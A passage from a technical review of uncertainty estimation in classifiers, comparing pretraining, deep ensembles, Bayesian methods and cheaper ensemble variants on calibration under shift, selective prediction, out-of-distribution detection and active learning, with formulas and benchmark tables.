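Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit on pretraining loss accounts for about 95% of the variation in the overall score but only 58% of the variation in the uncertainty score. Much of that 58% may come from one task, detecting unknown classes, which follows pretraining performance closely. When Tran and colleagues correlated each task separately with the validation loss, calibration error and calibration AUROC were the two exceptions to the general pattern. On CIFAR-10, calibration AUROC fell from 0.936 for the medium-sized Plex to 0.892 for the large one, although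 the figure is imprecise because a model with over 99% accuracy makes very few errors on this dataset.

Uncertainty methods also improved the largest pretrained models. Every method that Tran and colleagues compared at this size ranked better on average than the plain model. Plex roughly halved the plain model's ECE on familiar images, where it was already below 2.5%, and lowered it by roughly 3% on shifted images.

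How much a method helps also depends on when in training it is added. On ImageNet, BatchEnsemble did better on all three measures when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning than when used only in fine-tuning. Deep ensembles also did better when their members were pretrained separately. The Gaussian-process and heteroscedastic layers worked about as well when added only in fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning replaces the last layer anyway. A developer who downloads someone else's pretrained network can therefore get the full benefit of a new last layer but not of BatchEnsemble.

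Pretraining also helps less when the new images differ from the pretraining images. Plex tended to score lower on datasets unlike ordinary web photographs, such as overhead images of land and slides of bowel cancer, while dataset size made no clear difference. On familiar retina scans, an ensemble trained from scratch beat every pretrained model.

### Pretraining and ensembles together

The broadest test of the two approaches comes from Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts instead of artificial distortions:

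- In two collections of web photographs, the test images show different subtypes of the training classes.
- Wildlife cameras photograph animals in new locations.
- A model trained on photographs has to recognise the same objects in other types of image.
- Mammograms come from different scanners.
- Chest X-rays and retina scans come from different equipment and patients.
- Tissue slides come from laboratories with other staining methods.

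For each task, the team trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four *foundation models*, which are large pretrained models meant for many tasks. For the medical tasks, they also fine-tuned a fifth, pretrained on biomedical images. They did all of this with each of five training losses, then applied ten methods for correcting the finished models' confidence.

The fine-tuned models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data, whichever correction the team used. After a further test, the team attributed the better calibration to pretraining rather than to the foundation models' larger size.

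Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three randomly chosen models they had trained. Ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated. So on these tasks, pretraining and ensembling each improved calibration in a way the other did not. But the members generally had different architectures or pretraining, so they could differ much more than several fine-tuned copies of one model would.

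The order of steps also mattered. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it once to the averaged prediction often gave better calibration on familiar data. One likely reason is that averaging always lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_m(k)$$

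Averaging an ensemble's predictions lowers confidence when its members disagree on the most likely label. If one member gives "cat" 90% and another gives "dog" 70% and "cat" 30%, their average confidence is 80%, but the averaged prediction gives "cat" only 60%. An ensemble is also usually more accurate than its members, so an ensemble of well-calibrated members tends to be underconfident on familiar data. This leaves a margin for accuracy to drop when the data shift before the ensemble becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling after averaging removes that margin.

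The same reasoning could explain why a correction that helped single models often made ensembles' calibration worse. For single models, the best correction for shifted data added texture photographs, unrelated to the task, to the ordinary calibration images. About one for every ten ordinary images worked well. The added photographs may have lowered the ensembles' confidence further when averaging had already lowered it enough.

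Developers can also improve calibration during training. *Label smoothing* trains the network to give the correct label slightly less than 100% probability, and *entropy regularisation* rewards it for spreading probability across the labels. Among models trained from scratch and not corrected after training, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets, and halved it on the two collections of web photographs. The combination made no consistent difference when the models were corrected after training.

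### When pretrained models are underconfident

ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, separate them by leaving out the absolute value:

$$\text{sECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\big(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big)$$

A positive value means that the model is mostly underconfident, and a negative value means that it is mostly overconfident.

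Older networks were typically overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer pretrained image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% vs. 81.8%) but worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094 vs. 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 vs. 0.021.

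Distorting the images raised the older models' ECE and lowered the newer models'. On ImageNetV2, a fresh set of photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. Hekler and colleagues explain the newer models' improvement as two errors that partly cancel. If they are right, the improvement doesn't show that pretraining solves the problem. For example, a model with 86% accuracy and an average confidence of 77% is underconfident by 9 points. If a shift lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to only 72%, the gap shrinks to 3 points, even though its confidence has fallen by less than half as much as its accuracy.

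Correcting the underconfidence can therefore worsen calibration on badly distorted images. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the second-highest distortion strength and by 0.034 at the highest. A developer who tests only on familiar images would see a clear improvement and miss this increase in error.

The pattern also depends on the data. After fine-tuning on images of skin lesions, ConvNeXt and BEiT had higher calibration errors when distortion made them less accurate, as older models do. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from the models' training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, not their architecture. They did not test ensembles.

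### Satellite images under cloud

The clearest case against relying on pretraining comes from satellite and aerial images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks, eight of them pretrained on such images. For each of four datasets, they trained a linear classifier on each frozen network's features, then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

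On clear images, the networks pretrained on satellite data and those pretrained on ordinary photographs were about equally accurate and well calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. Medium cloud cut the average accuracy from 84% to 34%, and ECE rose much more for the networks pretrained on satellite data:

| Pretraining | ECE under medium cloud | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
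| Satellite or aerial images | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Ensembles improved calibration only under some conditions. For one network, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.009 under light cloud and 0.026 under medium cloud, but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

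These ensembles are a weak test of the method, because each consists of five linear classifiers trained on the same frozen features. Such a classifier has essentially one best solution, so five training runs should produce similar classifiers. If cloud makes a forest's features resemble a lake's, all five will probably predict "lake". Lehmann and colleagues found that cloud and other distortions changed the features of networks pretrained on satellite images less than those of the other networks, even though the satellite networks' features lost just as much information about the task. Those features therefore gave the classifiers little indication of a problem.

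Several differences may explain the contrast with Roschewitz and colleagues. They built ensembles from different networks with different features, studied natural shifts, and fine-tuned the pretrained networks. Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning would improve calibration under cloud. But their result shows that it is hard to predict how much a deep ensemble will help without knowing which parts its members share.

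### Three networks with separate pretraining

At the other extreme, Lafage and colleagues trained three medium-sized Vision Transformers separately, pretraining each on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuning it on ImageNet. The table compares one of these networks with the ensemble of all three and with MIMO, a method that uses less compute by training several subnetworks inside a single network.

| Measure | One network | Ensemble of three | MIMO |
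|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 82.2% | 80.6% |
| Log-loss | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ECE | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Share of images it can answer with 5% errors | 64.2% | 67.6% | 65.7% |
| Near unknown classes, AUROC | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.781 |
| Far unknown classes, AUROC | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.891 |

The ensemble improved everything except calibration, which was already good. Temperature scaling brought the ensemble's ECE back to 0.01 but lowered its AUROC for detecting far unknown classes to 0.912, removing about two thirds of its gain in AUROC. MIMO improved selective prediction nearly half as much as the ensemble did, but was worse than a single network at detecting far unknown classes.

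Lafage and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used a U-Net to label every pixel in street scenes. An ensemble of four separate networks made fewer errors than one network and could label 98.5% of pixels at a 5% error rate, up from 96.8%, but its ECE was about three times as high. They attribute the higher ECE to the way they altered images during training. An ensemble can therefore improve how a model ranks its predictions by confidence while making the confidence values less accurate, and anyone comparing models on ECE alone would have rejected both ensembles.

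### Why fine-tuned copies agree too much

Most developers can't afford to pretrain a large model three times, so they usually build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained checkpoint several times with different random seeds. Each copy starts with a different last layer and is trained on the data in a different order, but all the other weights start out the same.

According to *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025), fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model tend to settle in the same *loss basin*, a connected region of weight settings that all fit the data well. They therefore lack much of the variety that different starting weights create. *Model soups*, which average the weights of several fine-tuned copies into one network, are evidence for a shared basin because they often perform nearly as well as an ensemble of the copies. If high-loss regions separated the copies, the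 averaged weights would probably land in one and perform badly.

A simple formula shows how similarity limits an ensemble. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

Averaging five members cuts the variance by 64% when ρ = 0.2, but by only 8% when ρ = 0.9, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members couldn't cut it by more than 10%. Copies fine-tuned from one checkpoint also share its mistaken associations, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all the members make.

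Seligmann and colleagues compared ensembles and Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts that includes satellite images, wildlife photographs and online comments. All but one of the tasks involved fine-tuning. Ensembles, including ensembles of Bayesian models, generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin. But ensembles failed when the team fine-tuned large language models, which the shared basin might explain.

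Two Bayesian methods did best on those models. Variational inference in the last layer had by far the highest accuracy. SWAG, which saves the weights at intervals during training and fits a bell curve to them, had the best calibration. Both methods cover only the area around a single solution, which has long been a weakness compared with ensembles. This weakness may matter less when fine-tuning stays inside one basin.

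Ensembles still help on some language tasks. In the Plex tests, they usually performed best on sentence pairs and chatbot requests. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) also reports gains from ordinary ensembles on film reviews with BERT and on school science questions with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2. The table includes two ensembles that use fewer resources and BLoB, a Bayesian method that learns a distribution over a small set of added weights.

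| Method | Reviews, accuracy | Reviews, ECE | Science, accuracy | Science, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 92.5% | 0.064 | 84.7% | 0.134 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.2% | 0.047 | 85.8% | 0.099 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 92.7% | 0.038 | 86.0% | 0.090 |
| Singular-value ensemble | 92.0% | 0.028 | 85.8% | 0.038 |
| BLoB, ten samples | not tested | not tested | 85.5% | 0.036 |

On the science questions, the Bayesian method had the lowest calibration error, with nearly the same accuracy as the ensembles. The comparison isn't quite even, because some figures come from earlier papers and the science ensembles have from 3 to 16 members. These tests also use familiar data, while Seligmann and colleagues focused on shifted data.

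### Cheaper ways to get different opinions

Zhou and colleagues avoid the shared basin by pairing a large model with a much smaller one of a different design and with its own pretraining. For example, they pair a ConvNeXt that has 89 million weights and an ImageNet accuracy of 84.1% with a network a tenth of its size and an accuracy of 79.7%. The small "sidekick" adds only about 11% to the compute. The pair's scores are a weighted sum:

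$$f_{\text{duo}}(x) = T_{\text{large}}\, f_{\text{large}}(x) + T_{\text{small}}\, f_{\text{small}}(x)$$

The two weights come from validation data, by the same procedure as temperature scaling. If the sidekick is useless, its weight can go to 0.

Suppose the large model has weight 0.8, the sidekick has weight 0.3, and the two labels are "cat" and "dog". The large model scores "cat" 3 points above "dog" on each of two images. On the first, the sidekick scores "cat" 2 points higher, so the combined lead is 3 points and the confidence is 0.95. On the second, the sidekick scores "dog" 1 point higher, so the lead falls to 2.1 points and the confidence to 0.89. The answer is "cat" for both images, but the second is more likely to go to a human.

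Across five test sets of ordinary and shifted photographs, the pairs always ranked their errors better than the large model alone, even with the smallest sidekicks. They could also answer more images at a fixed accuracy of 98%. Most of the gain came from better ranking, because it remained when Zhou and colleagues used the pair's confidence but kept the large model's answers. Averaging the two models with equal weights often reduced accuracy when the sidekick was small. Calibration barely changed, since temperature scaling had already corrected the large model. The experiments cover only image classification.

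Turkoglu and colleagues keep one pretrained network and force its copies to use it differently. They split each weight matrix W into fixed directions, U and V, and a list of strengths, the *singular values* Σ. Each member m has its own strengths:

$$W^{(m)} = U\,\Sigma^{(m)}\,V^{\top}$$

Training changes only the strengths, each member's last layer and a set of small offsets. All members start within about 1% of the original strengths and drift apart during training. Eight members add only about 1% to BERT's size. LoRA-Ensemble, which adds two thin matrices per layer for each member, adds 10%, and a deep ensemble adds 700%. The input still has to pass through the network once per member, so the method saves memory but not computation.

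The table shows results for image networks with four-member ensembles. The pets test allowed only about 200 training steps.

| Method | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Unknown classes (CIFAR-10), AUROC | Pets accuracy | Pets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.1% | 0.062 | 0.766 | 81.4% | 0.086 |
| One network, singular values only | 82.6% | 0.011 | 0.776 | 87.2% | 0.019 |
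| Deep ensemble | 85.4% | 0.039 | 0.792 | 89.2% | 0.133 |
| BatchEnsemble | 82.9% | 0.029 | 0.788 | 70.5% | 0.487 |
| LoRA-Ensemble | 88.2% | 0.011 | 0.828 | 86.1% | 0.090 |
| Singular-value ensemble | 85.6% | 0.021 | 0.816 | 90.1% | 0.022 |

One network with only its singular values tuned (second row) had a lower ECE than the full singular-value ensemble on both datasets. The improvement in calibration over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from changing less of the pretrained network, not from having several members. On a small texture dataset, tuning only the singular values raised accuracy from 60.2% to 78.4%, and going from one member to four added only 1.1 points. The ensemble helped more with CIFAR-100 accuracy and with detecting unknown classes.

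BatchEnsemble's collapse on the pets fits the Plex finding that it works best when used from pretraining onward, although 200 steps may also have been too few for it. Pretraining reduced the benefit of ordinary ensembles, but singular-value ensembles depend on it even more than BatchEnsemble does. They were the worst method on CIFAR-100 when started from random weights, because the fixed directions then contain nothing useful. They beat the deep ensemble when started from DINOv2, the best of the three starting points tested.

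### What the extra compute buys

The next table shows what share of a single network's error each ensemble removed, when both had the same kind of training. For unknown classes, the error is the gap between the AUROC and a perfect 1.

| | Lafage and colleagues: three networks with separate pretraining | Turkoglu and colleagues: four-member singular-value ensemble, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run | 3 times | 4 times |
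| Classification errors removed | 8% | 17% |
| Gap removed, near unknown classes | 4% | 18% |
| ECE | rose from 0.01 to 0.03 | rose from 0.011 to 0.021 |

Each additional network therefore removed about 4% of the errors in one case and 6% in the other. The best use of compute varies by task:

- **Accuracy:** A larger pretrained model is usually the better purchase, as Plex found at four times the compute. Ensembles make more sense for developers who already use the largest model available to them, or whose data look unlike anything in the pretraining set.
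- **Calibration on familiar data:** Temperature scaling takes seconds and gives most of the possible improvement. An ensemble may need the same correction afterwards.
- **Calibration under shift:** This is where Roschewitz and colleagues make the strongest case for paying three times the running cost. Three different public models also avoid the cost of pretraining, which three copies of a new model would not.
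- **Selective prediction:** Sidekicks are far cheaper than full ensembles. Zhou and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 10 to 15% for 10 to 20% more compute. The three networks of Lafage and colleagues reduced the average error across all rejection rates by 11% for 200% more, though on a different set of models.
- **Unknown classes:** A better score can be worth more than a better model. On ImageNet against Places365, switching to the maximum logit improved detection far more than a deep ensemble did, at no extra cost.
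- **Ambiguous labels:** On ImageNet, only the deep ensemble beat Plex, and at a higher cost.
- **Calibration after few examples:** In the Plex tests, extra compute bought almost nothing.

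## Why do different tasks favour different uncertainty methods?

Most uncertainty tasks amount to ranking inputs, and the ideal ranking for one task can be poor for another. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) works out the ideal ranking for four common tasks, then tests whether real methods show the same conflict between tasks.

### Risk, Bayes risk and regret

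Suppose 90% of people label a picture "cat" and 10% label it "dog". The best possible forecast is 90/10, which still has an average log-loss of 0.33 because people disagree. A model that predicts 55/45 has an average log-loss of 0.62. Matching the human split would remove 0.29 of that.

For any input x, let T(x) be the model's expected loss, or *risk*. Let A(x) be the *Bayes risk*, the expected loss of the best possible prediction, which requires knowing the true probabilities. The difference is the *regret*:

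$$E(x) = T(x) - A(x)$$

If the loss is the log-loss, p is the true distribution and q is the model's, the risk splits into two familiar quantities:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{Bayes risk}} + \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)}_{\text{regret}}$$

The Bayes risk is the entropy of the true labels, which is the aleatoric part. The regret is the KL divergence that the Plex suite uses to measure label uncertainty. Plex averages the regret over a dataset, whereas Paplhám and colleagues test whether a model's uncertainty can identify the images with high regret.

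Many epistemic scores also estimate regret. For a Bayesian method, the mutual information between label and weights equals the log-loss regret averaged over the posterior. The true regret differs because it depends on the actual label probabilities, which are unknown.

The regret depends on the loss. In the cat example, it is 0.29 for the log-loss and 0.245 for the Brier score (without the factor 1/K). If the loss only counts wrong labels, the regret is 0 because the model still chooses "cat".

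### The ideal score for each task

| Task | Ideal score for an input x |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | The risk T(x) |
| Regret task | The regret E(x) |
| OOD detection | How much more common x is in the new data than in the familiar data |
| Active learning | How much the label of x would lower the retrained model's average risk |

The goal of selective prediction is a low average loss on the inputs the model answers, so the model should abstain wherever its risk exceeds some threshold, regardless of the source of that risk.

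**The regret task** comes from *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025). Their model abstains only where its expected regret exceeds a fixed penalty, which means it had too little data to predict well. In their example, the model learns the straight line y = 0.5x + 1 from ten examples scattered around 0, with noise whose variance grows from 0.1 at x = −8 to 2.66 at x = 0. If the penalty for abstaining is 2 and the loss is the squared error, an ordinary selective predictor abstains at x = 0, in the middle of its data, because the noise alone gives an expected loss of 2.66. A predictor that uses only regret makes a prediction there, because the ten examples fix the height of the line at 0 fairly well and no other model could remove the noise.

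**OOD detection** has to separate two collections of inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best score is the ratio of their densities:

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)}$$

New inputs can be detected by scoring each input by its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the familiar data. No other score detects more of the new inputs at the same rate of false alarms. If a kind of image makes up 1% of the new data and 0.1% of the familiar data, its score is 10, whether or not the model labels it correctly. Collecting more familiar training data would reduce the regret but leave this ratio unchanged.

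In **active learning**, the ideal single input to label is the one with the largest *expected error reduction*, the average drop in risk over all inputs after retraining with the new label. Retraining can't change the Bayes risk, so the whole drop is in regret. A model may have very high regret on a strange photograph, but if no other input resembles it, labelling it improves little, and labelling a common kind of image with moderate regret can help more. Computing this score exactly would mean retraining the network for every candidate and every possible label, so practitioners use scores that need less computation, such as mutual information.

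### One family for risk and regret

Selective prediction and the regret task turn out to be the two ends of one family. Suppose a developer wants the model to answer as many inputs as possible while keeping both its average risk and its average regret on those inputs within set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule answers x exactly when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

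for some threshold τ and some weight λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ the rule uses the total risk, since A and E have equal weights, and at λ = 1 it uses regret alone. The theorem assumes that the average risk and regret are finite and that ties between inputs have probability zero.

The proof goes as follows:

1. Let C(x) be the probability of answering x. The share of inputs answered is the average of C(x).
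2. Take the best rule and call its share ρ. The two limits r and γ then become limits on plain averages: C(x)T(x) may average at most rρ, and C(x)E(x) at most γρ.
3. Attach a penalty to each limit, ν₁ ≥ 0 for risk and ν₂ ≥ 0 for regret. Since T = A + E, the best rule minimises the average of C(x)ψ(x), where ψ(x) = ν₁A(x) + (ν₁ + ν₂)E(x) − 1.
4. Each input can now be decided separately: answer it if ψ(x) is negative and abstain if ψ(x) is positive.
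5. Divide by 2ν₁ + ν₂ so that the two weights add up to 1. This gives λ = (ν₁ + ν₂)/(2ν₁ + ν₂), which always lies between ½ and 1.

If the limit on regret has no effect, ν₂ is 0 and λ is ½. If the limit on risk has no effect, ν₁ is 0 and λ is 1.

The weight λ can change which of two pictures a task rejects first. On the first picture, people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the model does too, so A = 0.69 and E = 0. On the second, everyone chooses "cat" but the model gives it a probability of only 55%, so A = 0 and E = 0.60. Selective prediction rejects the first picture before the second, and the regret task does the opposite. The order switches at λ ≈ 0.54, so a modest extra weight on regret is enough to reverse it.

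### An example where everything is known

Tests on real data can't show how much the ideal rankings differ, because nobody knows the true densities and probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues therefore built an artificial problem with one input, x, between 0.01 and 1. The target curve oscillates quickly near the left end, where there is little noise. The training density drops to 2% of its usual level around x = 0.4, and the noise is large near the right end. They fitted a regression model to 50 points and used each task's ideal score to select 20% of the inputs.

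Selective prediction rejects inputs at the noisy right end. The regret task rejects inputs where the fitted curve is wrong, and OOD detection rejects inputs where training points are sparse. Active learning selects the inputs where a label would help most, and which inputs these are depends on whether the goal is to reduce error or to learn more about the weights.

The sets for selective prediction and the regret task share about two fifths of their inputs. The selective prediction set shares at most about 2% with any of the remaining sets, and no other pair shares much more than half. A method that estimated one of these quantities perfectly would therefore do badly on most of the other tasks. However, the example was designed to keep the difficult regions apart, and they may coincide in real data.

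### Fourteen methods on real images

To measure regret on real data, one needs the true label probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues used the spread of human labels in their place, on three sources of images:

- CIFAR-10H, with about fifty labels per image.
- DCIC, a collection of eight datasets on subjects such as plankton, tree species and microscopy.
- APPA-REAL, photographs of faces for which several people guessed the person's age.

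For each task, they ranked fourteen methods (fifteen on DCIC) by how well their epistemic scores did. For selective prediction and regret they used a normalised area, which is 0 for the ideal order and 1 for a random one, so that a method gains nothing from better predictions alone. The table shows the rank correlations between the rankings for different tasks.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
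|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near OOD detection | 0.18 | not tested | 0.64 |
| Regret and far OOD detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Far OOD detection and active learning | 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.31 |
| Regret and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The last row shows that chance differences between training runs can't explain the low correlations. (The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much from run to run.) With only fourteen methods, any correlation below about 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so 0.18 and 0.04 are rough figures. We can be much more confident that they are lower than 0.96.

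On CIFAR-10H, a method's rank can vary widely from task to task. DDU trains one network and models the density of its features. Evidential networks output a distribution over possible label probabilities. Ranks are in brackets.

| Method | Near OOD, AUROC | Active learning, average accuracy | Regret, normalised area | Regret, raw area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 (1) | 0.831 (1) | 0.478 (8) | 0.136 (3) |
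| DDU | 0.899 (2) | 0.673 (13) | 0.438 (5) | 0.156 (4) |
| SWAG | 0.822 (11) | 0.798 (4) | 0.246 (2) | 0.112 (1) |
| SNGP | 0.816 (12) | 0.731 (10) | 0.370 (3) | 0.122 (2) |
| Evidential network | 0.861 (5) | 0.807 (3) | 0.153 (1) | 0.814 (14) |

The deep ensemble ranks first at near OOD detection and active learning but eighth at ordering inputs by regret. On DCIC, DDU had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection (0.921) but ranked fourteenth of fifteen on regret. Its normalised area for regret was 0.949, hardly better than that of a random order.

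The normalised area is the right measure for comparing uncertainty scores, but a developer choosing a model needs the raw area in the last column. The evidential network orders its regret best, but its regret is so high overall that its raw area is six times the deep ensemble's.

How methods rank on the regret task also depends on the loss. On CIFAR-10H, regret rankings based on two losses have correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. DDU moves from fifth to first if the loss counts only wrong labels, and the evidential network moves from first to thirteenth with the Brier score. A developer would need to choose the loss before using the regret task to identify the best method.

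### When selective prediction and regret separate

The two tasks rank methods alike on CIFAR-10H because risk and regret put the images in almost the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.99. This is partly because the models are trained on a single label per image. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its first choice on every image. Its regret is about 0.05 on a clear image and 0.56 on one where people split 60/40. The ambiguous image also has the higher Bayes risk, so risk and regret rise together.

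Training on the full spread of human labels weakens this link, because the model can learn to be unsure about ambiguous images. On DCIC it lowered the median share of the risk that is regret from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.76. Among the DCIC datasets with stable regret rankings, the effect was strongest on Treeversity#6, a set of tree images:

| Training labels, Treeversity#6 | Share of risk that is regret | Correlation of risk and regret over images | Correlation of the two rankings of methods |
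|---|---|---|---|
| One label per image | 59% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| All human labels | 23% | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The rankings for different tasks can be similar even when regret makes up a small share of the risk. On APPA-REAL, regret makes up only 35% of the risk, but the two rankings have a correlation of 0.92.

An active-learning test can give a low score to a perfect estimate of regret. On DCIC, Paplhám and colleagues used the current model's true regret to choose which images to label next. Choosing by ordinary scores from the same network, such as its entropy, worked better in 79 of 81 comparisons. With one label per image, choosing by true regret was worse than choosing at random on six of seven datasets. On APPA-REAL, by contrast, it beat random choice for all fourteen methods when they trained on all the human labels.

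### Do methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

If different tasks need different mixtures of noise and ignorance, a method that estimated both accurately could serve several tasks. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether current methods do this in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using pretrained ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and a different network for CIFAR-10.

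Twelve of the methods produce several predictions per input, and the usual entropy formula turns these into an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates capture nearly the same thing. Some correlation might come from the data, since ImageNet has fewer ambiguous images to learn from, but they estimated that this could account for at most 0.45.

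Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true components can be strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between true Bayes risk and true regret was 0.87, so accurate estimates of the two should also be correlated. This weakens the argument on CIFAR-10 but not necessarily on ImageNet, which they did not test.

They propose a different measure, the *Pareto gap*. The ideal rules for all values of λ trace out the best achievable combinations of inputs answered, risk and regret. The gap measures how far a method falls short of these combinations when it uses the best weighted sum of its own two estimates. A gap of 0 is ideal, and 1 corresponds to a random order. On CIFAR-10H, a low correlation between the estimates was no sign of a small gap:

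| Method | Correlation between its two estimates | Pareto gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.064 |
| PostNet | 0.980 | 0.294 |
| SWAG | 0.946 | 0.132 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.772 | 0.262 |
| DDU | 0.643 | 0.264 |
| NatPN | −0.625 | 0.280 |

The evidential network's two estimates are nearly identical, but they come closest to the ideal. NatPN also outputs a distribution over probabilities, but its two estimates move in opposite directions, and its epistemic estimate ranks regret worse than chance.

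Mucsányi and colleagues' practical conclusion is better supported than their argument for it. Among the DCIC datasets with stable regret rankings, risk and regret differ most on Pig and Treeversity#6, so separate estimates should be especially useful there. But compared with a method's best single estimate, the best combination of its two estimates typically reduced the gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6. The remaining gaps were large, at 0.40 and 0.28, even though the weights were chosen on the test images.

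### Accuracy and tuning also change the ranking

Methods change places partly because tasks have different ideal scores, and partly because many measures also reward the accuracy of the underlying classifier. In the tests by Mucsányi and colleagues, evidential networks were considerably better than other methods at ranking their own errors on ImageNet, but they lost this lead on the accuracy-rejection curve because they made more errors. This matches the contrast between the evidential network's normalised and raw areas on CIFAR-10H.

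Some methods had also been tuned for the task they were tested on. The Mahalanobis distance was best at telling distorted ImageNet images from ordinary ones, but it was the only method trained on distortions of the same strength. Its advantage disappeared when the distortions were one step stronger. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which both use validation data to adjust confidence, had much lower calibration error than an ordinary network but were no better at ranking wrong predictions as less certain than correct ones.

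No method was clearly best for ambiguous labels. Almost all of them had a correlation of between 0.37 and 0.46 with human disagreement, while the Mahalanobis distance had none. Mucsányi and colleagues see this lack of correlation as useful because a score that detects unfamiliar images but is unaffected by ambiguity could be paired with an ordinary network's entropy. The correlation between these two scores was only 0.15. However, the Pareto gaps show that a low correlation alone doesn't make a pair useful.

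### The probly results

Hofman and colleagues compared methods on three tasks in their probly benchmark. The table shows some of their ImageNet results. The credal wrapper uses the same ten networks as the deep ensemble but keeps the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each label.

| Method | Area under accuracy-rejection curve | Near unknown classes, AUROC | Far unknown classes, AUROC |
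|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The deep ensemble beats the single network by 0.041 on far unknown classes, but by only 0.006 on near unknown classes and 0.008 at selective prediction. Few other methods beat the single network at selective prediction at all. The Laplace approximation matches the ensemble's lead on far unknown classes using one network, so that gain doesn't require an ensemble.

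Temperature scaling gives the clearest evidence of a conflict between tasks. It doesn't change any predicted labels, so any change in performance must come from reordering the uncertainties. This reordering made selective prediction worse and the detection of unknown classes better.

The formula used to calculate uncertainty also affects performance, and the effect depends on the task. Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure based only on each member's top label. For the deep ensemble, selective prediction hardly changed, but the AUROC for detecting texture images fell from 0.825 to 0.762. The epistemic part of the new measure is zero whenever all members choose the same label, which they do for most images, both familiar and unfamiliar.

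In active learning, epistemic uncertainty did worse than its definition would suggest. On one tabular dataset, a plain network averaged 87.5% accuracy with randomly chosen examples. A deep ensemble averaged 78.3% with examples chosen by epistemic uncertainty and 85.7% with examples chosen by total uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that noise is highest near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are informative. On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles did best, mainly because they are better classifiers. Even with randomly chosen examples, they matched a single network trained on carefully chosen ones.

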